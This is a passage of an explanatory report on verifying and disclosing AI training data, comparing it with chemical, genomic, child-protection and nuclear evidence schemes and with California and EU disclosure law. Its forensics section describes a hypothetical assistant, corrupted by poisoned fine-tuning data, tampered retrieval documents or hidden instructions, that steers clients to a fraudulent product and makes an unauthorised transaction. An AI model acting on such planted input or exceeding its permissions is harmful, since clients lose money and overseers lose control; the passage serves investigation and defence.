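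The third reply comes from *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025), which examines what share of all possible data points could replace a given example within a tolerance of ε. Under certain assumptions, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the share is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, multiplied by a constant. A forger is therefore very unlikely to find a replacement by chance and would probably need unusual data, which an auditor could detect by comparing it with ordinary examples.

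This is compatible with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, because they let the minibatches grow while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. But it describes data points in a continuous space, whereas text consists of separate tokens and often exists in several copies.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a replacement an exact forgery if it reproduces the update perfectly and an approximate forgery if it only comes close. Bit-for-bit replay rules out approximate forgery if it covers enough information. OPEN-1B stores its weights in bfloat16, so rounding could hide a very small difference between two updates. Its digests also cover running averages of past gradients, stored in 32 bits, where the difference would be more likely to show up.

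One kind of exact forgery, misstating where a text came from, is trivial. If a newspaper article appears both on the paper's own site and on a site that copied it, the identical texts have the same effect on the weights. Replay can confirm that the developer trained on those words, but not where they came from. The same is true of text that another model generated. An auditor worried about distillation could see all the training text in a complete replay, but would still need access logs or payment records to learn who or what wrote it.

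### Where AI evidence is better

For some purposes, AI investigators have better evidence than nuclear ones. A digest identifies one exact file, whereas APS and AAAS say that the characteristics of nuclear material can't identify a source as specifically as fingerprints or DNA identify a person. Any number of laboratories can test identical copies of the file without using it up, but a nuclear laboratory may have only a trace of material. Checking a digest takes minutes even for a large model. APS and AAAS estimated that working out the age and production history of material after a nuclear explosion would take between a week and several months.

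AI models are also far easier to archive than nuclear material. The IAEA and several national laboratories keep nuclear samples, but APS and AAAS describe these archives as incomplete, and someone must obtain, transport and guard each new sample. A developer can save a model's entire state at any point in training. For OPEN-1B, each of these checkpoints takes about 10 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes. Its roughly 810 checkpoints would take up about 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. At the same rate, each checkpoint of a model the size of Solar Open would take up about a terabyte. Storing hundreds of those would cost a significant amount, but little compared with training the model.

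AI tests can also have exact error rates, as the training-order test does when the developer has shuffled the data at random. Nuclear investigators can't shuffle uranium deposits or reactors, so they estimate error rates from limited samples and expert judgement. AI researchers can also train models with and without a particular document and measure the difference, as Banaei and colleagues did.

Most of these advantages depend on what the developer did before and during training. If the developer deleted the checkpoints, published no digest and kept no record of the data order, an investigator can't recover this evidence from the final weights.

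## How chemistry, genomics and child protection share sensitive reference data

Governments never built the international nuclear data bank that specialists proposed in 2006, but other fields have shared sensitive reference data for years. Chemical weapons inspectors, geneticists and child-protection charities run schemes that give only some people access. Biologists have proposed a similar scheme for data that could help train dangerous AI models.

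### Chemical spectra for weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Its inspectors often need to find out whether a sample contains a scheduled chemical, one the treaty lists because people can use it as a weapon or to make one. Their main instrument separates the sample into its components and breaks each one into charged fragments. For each component, it produces a mass spectrum, which records the masses and amounts of the fragments, and a retention index, which compares the time the component took to pass through the instrument with the times of standard chemicals. The inspectors then look for a match in the OPCW Central Analytical Database (OCAD), which held data on some 5,000 chemicals, according to an OPCW poster from about 2014.

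Inspectors carry only part of the database. The full version that the OPCW (2026) released in January has six kinds of measurement, while the on-site version has only mass spectra and retention indices. A program lets inspectors select a smaller set for a particular inspection. They can use data on unscheduled chemicals only if the inspected state agrees. The OPCW (2025) repeated this condition when it considered more such data in July 2025.

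A sample from a factory may also contain trade secrets. Some companies therefore insist on a "restricted" mode, in which inspectors can't use general libraries of spectra to identify the other ingredients. The analysis then works much like a membership query, but it checks whether the sample contains a listed chemical. As a result, chemists may not be able to identify the sample fully. Inspectors split each sample into eight parts in case of a dispute. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five for outside laboratories.

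Member states, however, can get the full database, either by collecting a DVD or USB stick at the OPCW's main building or by requesting a download by email. Any laboratory in a member state may use it, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers. Sharing it this widely is fairly safe because a spectrum helps a laboratory recognise a nerve agent but doesn't show how to make one. The OPCW can't see what a laboratory looks up in its copy, so the main controls apply to what goes into the database.

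The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) sets out these controls. A laboratory that submits a spectrum must give its name, the chemical's structure and the instrument settings. At least three specialists in the technique, all members of a Validation Group, review the data and agree whether to accept, reject or postpone them. The group sends accepted data to the OPCW's Director-General, who asks the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to approve them. Under rules that the OPCW (2001) adopted and later amended, leading members of the group sign for the contents of each new version, and a quality manager from a separate office reviews and certifies the process.

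Governments nominate the specialists, and those from rival states work together. In September 2025 an American chaired the group and a Russian coordinated the reviews of mass spectra, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025).

The process is careful but slow. At that meeting the group was still working through about 350 data sets that it had evaluated earlier but that had never gone to the Council. Gaps in the database matter because inspectors can't match a chemical that isn't there. The poison used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was unscheduled, according to a Government of Canada treaty document. The OPCW still confirmed its identity, but a search limited to scheduled chemicals would have missed it.

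Errors also get through. In July 2025 the Council approved the removal of 25 entries, listed in the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025). Twenty-three were duplicates, and the other two gave the wrong name and structure for one chemical. Member states could ask for copies of the data and object beforehand, but none objected. A wrong entry could cause a false positive, which could lead to an accusation against a state.

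OCAD can identify a chemical but is poorly suited to working out how or where someone made it. For that, investigators need to know which impurities each production method leaves behind. In *Chemical Forensics*, the OPCW's advisers propose a new database for this and expect two objections. Governments fear that raw measurements would reveal which laboratory made a reference sample, and details of production methods could help someone make a weapon.

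The advisers suggest leaving out raw data at first and sharing only the minimum about production methods. Laboratories in several countries could also make the same chemical in the same way, so that no single laboratory stands out. The database would label an impurity "presumptive" if one laboratory had reported it and "confirmed" if at least two had. The advisers also mention blockchain as a way to anonymise contributions, but this seems unlikely to solve the problem, because removing a laboratory's name doesn't remove the peculiarities of its measurements. The Validation Group was more cautious than the advisers, and in September 2025 it recommended keeping forensic data out of both OCAD and its own larger working database for the time being.

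### Genomic data and summaries that reveal participants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of studies that look for genetic causes of disease. These studies compare people with and without a disease at places where human DNA commonly differs. According to NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), anyone could originally see summaries, such as how common each genetic variant was in each group, but only approved researchers could get data on individuals.

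The institution that submits a study has to certify that the data are suitable for sharing, and it sets limits on their use. Researchers and their institutions then apply to an NIH Data Access Committee. NIH's *Data Access Committees (DACs) Charge and Roster* (2008) tells the committees to check each request against those limits. If participants agreed only to cancer research, for example, the committee should refuse a request to study heart disease. For a large compilation of summary data, NIH's *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data* describes three more safeguards: an official at the researcher's institution has to co-sign the agreement, the researcher accepts a code of conduct, and NIH publishes the researcher's statement of how the data will be used.

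In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that the public summaries could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in a study. This could expose a diagnosis, because the summaries treated people with the disease as a separate group. The method requires the person's own genetic data, along with the frequency of each variant in the study and in a reference population. For each marker, it calculates

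D = |y − p| − |y − m|

where y is the variant's frequency in the person (0, 0.5 or 1, because people have two copies of most of their DNA), p is its frequency in the reference population and m is its frequency in the study. D is positive if the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. For someone who didn't take part, the positive and negative values roughly cancel out over many markers. A participant's average is slightly above zero, because that person's DNA pulled the study's frequencies towards it.

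Suppose a study has 1,000 participants and every variant has a frequency of exactly 0.3 in the population. Taking part raises a person's average D by about 0.0003. At any one marker, the random choice of participants shifts D by about 0.01, roughly 35 times as much, so a single marker reveals almost nothing. With 50,000 independent markers, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.00005, and a participant's score is typically 6.4 standard errors above zero. In this example, the typical score in standard errors is about 0.9 × √(markers/participants). With 100,000 participants, it would be only 0.6, too little to identify anyone.

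This is a form of membership inference, and like the tests on language models, it can fail if the comparison group doesn't match the study group. If the study recruited mostly people of one ancestry and the reference population was more mixed, someone of that ancestry who wasn't in the study could look like a participant.

By the end of August 2008, NIH had moved the summaries in its databases into controlled access. Zerhouni and Nabel (2008), in *Protecting Aggregate Genomic Data*, asked other scientists to help decide what to do next. NIH meant the restriction to be temporary and held a workshop on it in 2012, but the restriction lasted a decade. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) marked the return of most summaries to open access. It notes that researchers had kept publishing such results in journals, so the restriction had covered only NIH's own copies.

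Studies that the submitting institution considers sensitive can stay in controlled access. When NIH asked for comments on this plan, one respondent wanted an independent panel to confirm each of these decisions. That would have made it harder for an institution to restrict data merely to keep it from competitors.

Controlled access has also failed in more ordinary ways. NIH publishes a table of incidents, one of which was a configuration error that let an approved user download a dataset without permission. NIH had the user destroy the copy and all results based on it, then audited its system and changed the configuration. NIH could have the data destroyed because it knew who had it and could hold that person to an agreement.

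NIH has since tightened security. COGR (2024), an association of American research institutions, summarizes the stricter requirements for researchers and for people who build tools that handle the data. The separate terms for tool builders don't cover research (COGR, 2025). In September 2025 NIH also set required security standards for the archives themselves, which are now listed on the web page for its genomic data policy (NIH, 2014). For some data, NIH has offered approved researchers a browser that lets them look at individual records without downloading the dataset.

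### Hash lists of known abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them taken down. It can't send copies to companies that want to block these images, so it shares a list of hashes with them. A company can compare the hash of each uploaded picture with the list without receiving any of the original images. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo were the first to use the list, and all eligible IWF members were to get it next, according to the IWF's *Hash List “could be game-changer” in the global fight*.

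The IWF decides what goes on the hash list and makes the hashes with its own software, as its *Our Dynamic Lists* explains. It also maintains a list of web addresses, which it updates twice a day, removing addresses once the content is gone. The charity collects a "Hash List Global Deployment Audit" form, according to its confirmation page *Thank you for your help*, so it gathers at least some information from companies about how they use the hash list. The hash list has to stay restricted because, if it were public, an offender could check whether a picture was on it and keep altering the picture until it no longer matched.

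Child-protection groups use two kinds of hash. A digest matches only an identical file, so it misses a picture that has been saved again at lower quality. A perceptual hash changes very little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records one bit for each of 64 pairs of neighbouring squares, showing which is lighter. The software might report a match if two pictures differ in no more than five of these 64 bits. The proposal to hash nuclear measurements did not allow for small differences like these.

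Tolerance also produces false matches. If all the bits were random, two unrelated pictures would match with a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. Comparing 5.5 billion pictures with a list of a million hashes takes 5.5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, so it would produce about 2,500 false matches. Practical systems can use longer hashes, but real pictures resemble one another more than random bits do, so someone with legal authority to view the images needs to check the matches.

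LAION-5B shows how this works for an AI dataset. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, had published a list of more than five billion images with captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for abuse images. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the main steps:

1. The researchers selected web addresses that LAION's own safety filter had marked as unsuitable.
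2. They sent these to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing service from Microsoft.
3. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the images and confirmed which ones were abuse.

They also looked for pictures similar to those already found. According to samleecole, in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, they found 3,226 suspected cases in all, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. This was probably an undercount, because a search that starts from LAION's filter can miss pictures the filter passed as safe.

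Heise's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that LAION withdrew the dataset and asked users to delete their copies. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION also noted that European privacy law requires the immediate deletion of such data. The IWF and the Canadian Centre then gave LAION their lists of hashed images and links as of July 2024. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found, and released the cleaned dataset on 30 August. The dataset contains a link and a hash for each picture, not the picture itself, so LAION could search it without opening any images.

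LAION removed about one in every 2.5 million links. An auditor who inspected a million entries at random would have had a one in three chance of finding any of the removed links, so no practical spot check could have replaced the restricted lists.

The clean-up was limited. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, LAION's scientific lead describes the dataset as free of links to suspected material that its partners knew about, which does not cover abuse images that no charity had yet found. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION believes many of the removed links no longer worked. Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on the old version. Because the partners can't publish their lists, outsiders have to trust that the entries are correct and that LAION applied them properly.

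### Biosecurity levels for AI training data

There is broad agreement on which abuse images to restrict, but this is much harder to decide for biological data, because the same measurements may help researchers design both a vaccine and a more dangerous virus. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose limiting access to the data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to pathogen data.

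The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A dataset's level depends on how much it could add to a "capability of concern" if someone trained a model on it, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Data that connect a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour are therefore a greater concern than most other biological data. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. Most data would remain open, with an estimated 1% restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with a co-author.

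The same page describes the best evidence that this could work. The developers of Evo and ESM, two families of biological models, left out training data such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept the abilities the developers wanted.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can tell in advance which data points to remove to prevent a risky prediction while preserving a related beneficial one, so developers would have to exclude large amounts of data. For example, a model that can't predict whether a virus will become more harmful may also be unable to confirm that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless.

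The Evo and ESM results don't refute this, because their developers excluded whole categories of viruses rather than carefully chosen data points. The results do suggest that the loss can be small for researchers who don't work on those viruses. The people most likely to lose out are those who study dangerous viruses to defend against them, and they would need to be among the first to get access.

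Speed is another problem. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic, when scientists around the world needed data on a new virus. Weeks of vetting would be acceptable for a planned study but harmful in an outbreak. The scheme's operators could agree emergency rules in advance, but these would have to cover laboratories that had never applied for access.

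Political support is also uncertain. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but according to the abstract of the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed a more general appeal to prevent misuse. The US government wants to train AI on huge scientific datasets as quickly as possible, a goal that access rules could also serve. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly because American biological data are scattered among incompatible systems that researchers can't easily combine.

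### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Who decides | Who gets access | What they receive | Records | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCAD | Specialists validate, member states approve | Inspectors, and laboratories in member states | Part of the database on site, or a full copy | Reviews of each entry, signed certificates for each version | Wrong and duplicate entries, slow approval, missing chemicals |
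| NIH genomic data | Data Access Committees | Approved researchers, with their institutions | Data on individuals (most summaries are public) | Requests, signed agreements, public statements of purpose | Summaries revealed participants, and a software error released a dataset |
| Abuse-image hash lists | The IWF and similar charities | Members, and partners such as LAION | Hashes and links, without images | Deployment audit forms | New images are missing, and outsiders can't check the lists |
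| Biosecurity Data Levels | No operator yet | Vetted users, for about 1% of data | Depends on the level | None yet | Hard to choose the data, possible delays in an outbreak |

All four schemes restrict a narrow part of the data and leave the rest fairly open. The three that already operate also divide responsibility. OPCW member states must approve any spectrum a specialist wants to add, and a geneticist can get restricted data only if an institution shares the blame for misuse. For LAION-5B, child-protection organisations held the lists and LAION held the dataset.

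The working schemes also share spectra instead of production methods, summaries instead of genomes, and hashes instead of images, all of which are less sensitive than the originals. Homer and colleagues showed that such a substitute can still be unsafe, so the operator needs to test what it reveals to someone who already has other data about the person or item. A MinHash fingerprint of a training set, for example, leaks a small amount of information in this way. Anyone who has a particular document can hash it and check whether it produced one of the fingerprint's 400 values. If it did, the document was almost certainly in the set.

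An operator can't fully undo a release, but it can do more if it knows who has copies. NIH could tell one named researcher to destroy a dataset and confirm that the researcher had done so. LAION had published its dataset openly, so it could only ask people to delete their copies.

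## What AI developers disclose to the public, to authorities and to courts

Each AI developer keeps its own training artifacts, and no organisation holds reference data on AI models the way the OPCW holds spectra of chemicals. Outsiders see the artifacts only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. As of December 2026, the public gets short summaries of training data, European regulators can demand more detailed documents, and lawyers in some copyright cases can search the data itself.

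### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into five levels, according to what the developer provides.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data and how the developer processed them | Size, types of source, whether there is personal information |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | A description of how the developer got the data | Licences, contracts, suppliers, pay of the people who labelled the data |
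| 2a. Membership access | Answers to membership queries | An author asks whether a novel is in the dataset |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or the means to recreate part | A random sample, or the prompts that produced synthetic data |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | An auditor searches every file |

Someone with full access can work out most of what the other levels would reveal, but not the information in level 1b, because the files don't show whether people consented to the collection of their data or what the labellers earned.

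The level a person needs depends on the question. For privacy and copyright, Shen and colleagues compare the lowest level that would answer each question with what current law requires:

| Question | Level needed | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use any personal information? | 1a and 1b | Disclosure in California and, in some cases, the EU |
| Did it use information about me? | 2a | No membership access |
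| Did it buy or license its datasets? | 1b | Disclosure in California |
| Did it use my book? | 2a | No membership access |

The privacy half of this table slightly understates the protections in Europe. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people ask any organisation whether it is processing their personal data, which is close to a membership query. But under Article 11 a developer can refuse if it shows that it can't identify the person in its data, and a developer with trillions of words of web text may well be able to show that.

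Authors have no equivalent right. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on, and objects that this information often doesn't exist. This is a good objection to requiring developers to list every copyrighted work, because copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work and no register covers all works. The objection is weaker against membership access, where the author supplies the text and the developer only has to search for it.

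To offer membership access, developers would have to decide whether a quotation in a review counts as use of the book. They would also have to check who is asking, because a "yes" can reveal something private, as with hospital records. An answer would not establish for a copyright owner whether the use was legal. American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which needs no permission.

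### California's public summaries

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that a summary must address:

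- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data do for the system,
- the number of data points, for which a range can be enough, and their types,
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them,
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of customers),
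- how and why the developer cleaned or processed them,
- when the developer collected them and first used them,
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers weakened the bill after industry groups objected. The lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact counts and limited the law to generative AI.

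The law treats anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, so a company in Cursor's position has to describe the data it used for fine-tuning. But none of the 12 topics requires it to name the model it started from.

OpenAI's filing shows how little detail a developer may think is enough. The company describes the data for all its systems together, in four broad groups: public data, data from partners, information from users and the people who help train its models, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. A newspaper can't tell from these groups whether OpenAI used its archive, or whether the archive would count as public data or partner data. The mention of synthetic data doesn't help with a distillation dispute either, because such data could come from a company's own model or a rival's.

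Google's statement is also brief and covers products from Search and YouTube to Gemini, its main family of AI models. Google is more open about personal information, saying that some of its datasets include it. On copyright, Google says only that its datasets "may include" protected material, although the law requires it to say whether they do. Anthropic's filing is the most detailed of the three. In it, Anthropic tries to address every topic and gives some information on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the three is specific enough to guarantee protection for privacy or copyright.

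### The EU's public summary

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission has issued a template for the summary, which California has not done for its own disclosures, so readers can compare developers' answers.

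The template is more specific than AB 2013 because it requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, the internet domains from which they scraped the most content (usually the top 10%), and any earlier general-purpose model they modified. The last requirement would have covered the link between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5.

If a developer scraped five million domains, its list would include 500,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find its website on the list. A local paper might not, but that would not show that the developer hadn't scraped its site. Neither paper would learn which articles the developer used, or whether it had also collected copies from other sites. Other parts of the template are even less precise. A single box for the amount of text covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so OPEN-1B, which was trained on 400 billion, would share it with a model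 trained on 20 times as much.

The developers of Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre, have posted a summary of its training data for the EU alongside the model's weights. They trained the model on openly available data and published the scripts that prepare that data, so readers can rebuild much of the dataset and search it. When a company keeps its data secret, the public gets only the summary and has no data to check it against.

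### xAI's trade-secret case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It posted a limited summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would reveal some.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily to find good sources that their competitors aren't using. A rival who learns of those sources can use them too. xAI says consumers gain little from disclosure because they care about how well a model performs, not the technical details of its data. It concludes that the state's disclosure law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It also argues that the law is too vague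 and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. In Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a coalition supporting the state compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already filed without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts those filings, xAI will find it hard to argue that compliance must reveal anything valuable.

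xAI's argument is plausible for some of the 12 topics. The name of an obscure supplier of medical textbooks could be worth a lot to a competitor. It is much less plausible for others, such as whether the data include personal information. California's reply, though, has a price. The easiest way to defend the law against the trade-secret claim is to accept summaries as general as OpenAI's, which don't give a newspaper the information it wants.

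Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had argued mostly about the industry in general, and never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI may be able to fix this, because companies can often describe a secret to a judge in a sealed filing.

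The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. American courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to many laws that compel speech, but are more lenient about commercial speech. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied an intermediate test. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law. He found the argument that the word "dataset" is vague weaker, because xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

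xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech", while the coalition wants the judges to use an even more lenient test for factual disclosures. At the hearing on 18 November the three judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to comply.

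Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws, even if xAI (now called SpaceXAI) loses. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to challenge similar laws on similar grounds. Legislators can reduce that risk by changing what developers must disclose. For example, SB 53, another California law on AI, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the state leaves them out of its own public reports.

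### What European authorities can demand

The AI Act has a separate disclosure tier for authorities. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and provide it if the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or a national authority asks. They don't have to file it in advance. An annex to the Act lists the contents, which include:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters,
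- how the developer trained the model, and why it made its main design choices,
- the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them, and the number of data points,
- the computing power and time used for training.

This information is still at levels 1a and 1b, but it is far more detailed than what the public gets. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Exempt developers still have to publish the summary.

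Under Article 91 the Commission can request any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose and legal basis of each request and set a deadline. In certain circumstances, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly and ask for access to the model, including the source code. These powers took effect in August 2026, along with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

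Under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only what is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect trade secrets and source code, secure the material against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules resemble the "need to know" rule in the IAEA's draft guidance. They give developers some assurance, but they also mean that a newspaper can't use the documentation to find out whether a developer trained on its articles.

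For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act goes as far as level 2c. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training data where they need it for their work. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so regulators have little experience using this access.

### Searching training data for a lawsuit

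Copyright plaintiffs can get further than the public because American courts can order each side to show the other relevant evidence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books, and in September 2024 the two sides agreed how the authors' representatives would inspect the training data. The Hollywood Reporter described the main terms at the time:

- The data stay at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secured computer with no internet connection.
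- Reviewers sign a non-disclosure agreement, show identification and sign a visitors' log.
- They can't bring computers, phones or cameras into the room.
- They can take notes on a computer that OpenAI may supply, and copy the notes to another device at the end of the day under OpenAI's supervision, but the notes can't contain copies of the training data.

These terms give the highest level of access to very few people. They also show that courts and companies already treat training data as confidential. xAI cites a September 2024 order from this case in the trade secrets part of its motion.

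Shen and colleagues point out that an inspection can still miss copied text, because a lawyer without technical training might search only for exact passages and overlook a paraphrase, a translation or a copy full of typing errors. A developer who expected such a search could alter the texts before training on them. Lawyers also depend on the developer's machines. In the *New York Times* case, the newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased their results from one of two virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original file names and folders. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspapers had requested.

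An author usually has to file a lawsuit, and often defeat a motion to dismiss it, before seeing any of a developer's training data. The people who review the data promise confidentiality, so authors outside the case may learn nothing about what they find.

### How access changes an investigation

The same evidence problem arises after an AI system has caused harm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides investigations by what the investigator can reach. With white-box access, the investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers the material around a working system, such as its logs and the instructions it received, but not the weights or training data. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. For each kind of access,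 the paper describes how an investigator can collect, preserve and analyse evidence and report the findings.

In one hypothetical case, a financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant looks up documents in a database, called a retrieval store, and can carry out transactions. It begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a malicious instruction hidden in the assistant's input, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions.

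| | Model's developer (white box) | Advisory firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Prompts, logs, retrieval store, records of transactions | Harmful replies, and whatever the firm provides |
| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | Dated copies of the store and logs | Transcripts and the reported version of the model |
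| Finds | A link to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | A pattern of harm, but not its cause |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

One difficulty for regulators is that by the time they investigate, the developer has updated the model, so they can't test the version that did the harm. They have to test a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original, and their findings may not apply to the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that developers provide a verifiable, timestamped statement linking each observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. A signed record of the weights would cover only part of this, because the same weights can produce different behaviour with different instructions or documents.

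Investigators also have to collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the chip's memory may last less than a single request. The full text that the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Service logs and retrieval stores last longer, though the stores keep changing. Weights, training data and records of how they were made last longest. This longest-lasting evidence is often the most useful for finding the cause and the hardest for the victim to get, because the developer holds it.

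Preparation matters most for evidence that disappears quickly. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers will have to keep the logs. The logs should help a firm with grey-box access, but they won't provide the training data.

The confidence levels in the example are judgements rather than measurements, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a range of real investigations. A rating of "high" also describes only how much the developer can see. In this case the developer's own fine-tuning data was at fault, but a less honest developer could have blamed the firm's retrieval store, and neither the firm nor the regulator could have disproved the claim. An outside investigator with the same access would be more credible.

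Most legal disclosure doesn't fit neatly into the three categories, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge are idealised. A reader of an AB 2013 summary still has black-box access, plus a short description of the data. Under the inspection terms, the lawyers in *Tremblay* could search training data but didn't get the weights, so they couldn't use the weights to test whether a model's output came from a particular book.

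### What developers share about suspected copying

Developers have begun to tell one another about attempts to copy their models. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, it said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg reported in April that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to help detect distillation, but that uncertainty about competition law limited how much they could share.

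Information of this kind can help a company recognise a network of fraudulent accounts that has already targeted a rival. It is evidence of how someone used a service, but further evidence is needed to show that the answers were used to train a particular model. Training transcripts and secret fingerprint keys could help identify a copied model, but a developer has good reasons not to give either to a competitor. Outsiders can't examine what the members share.

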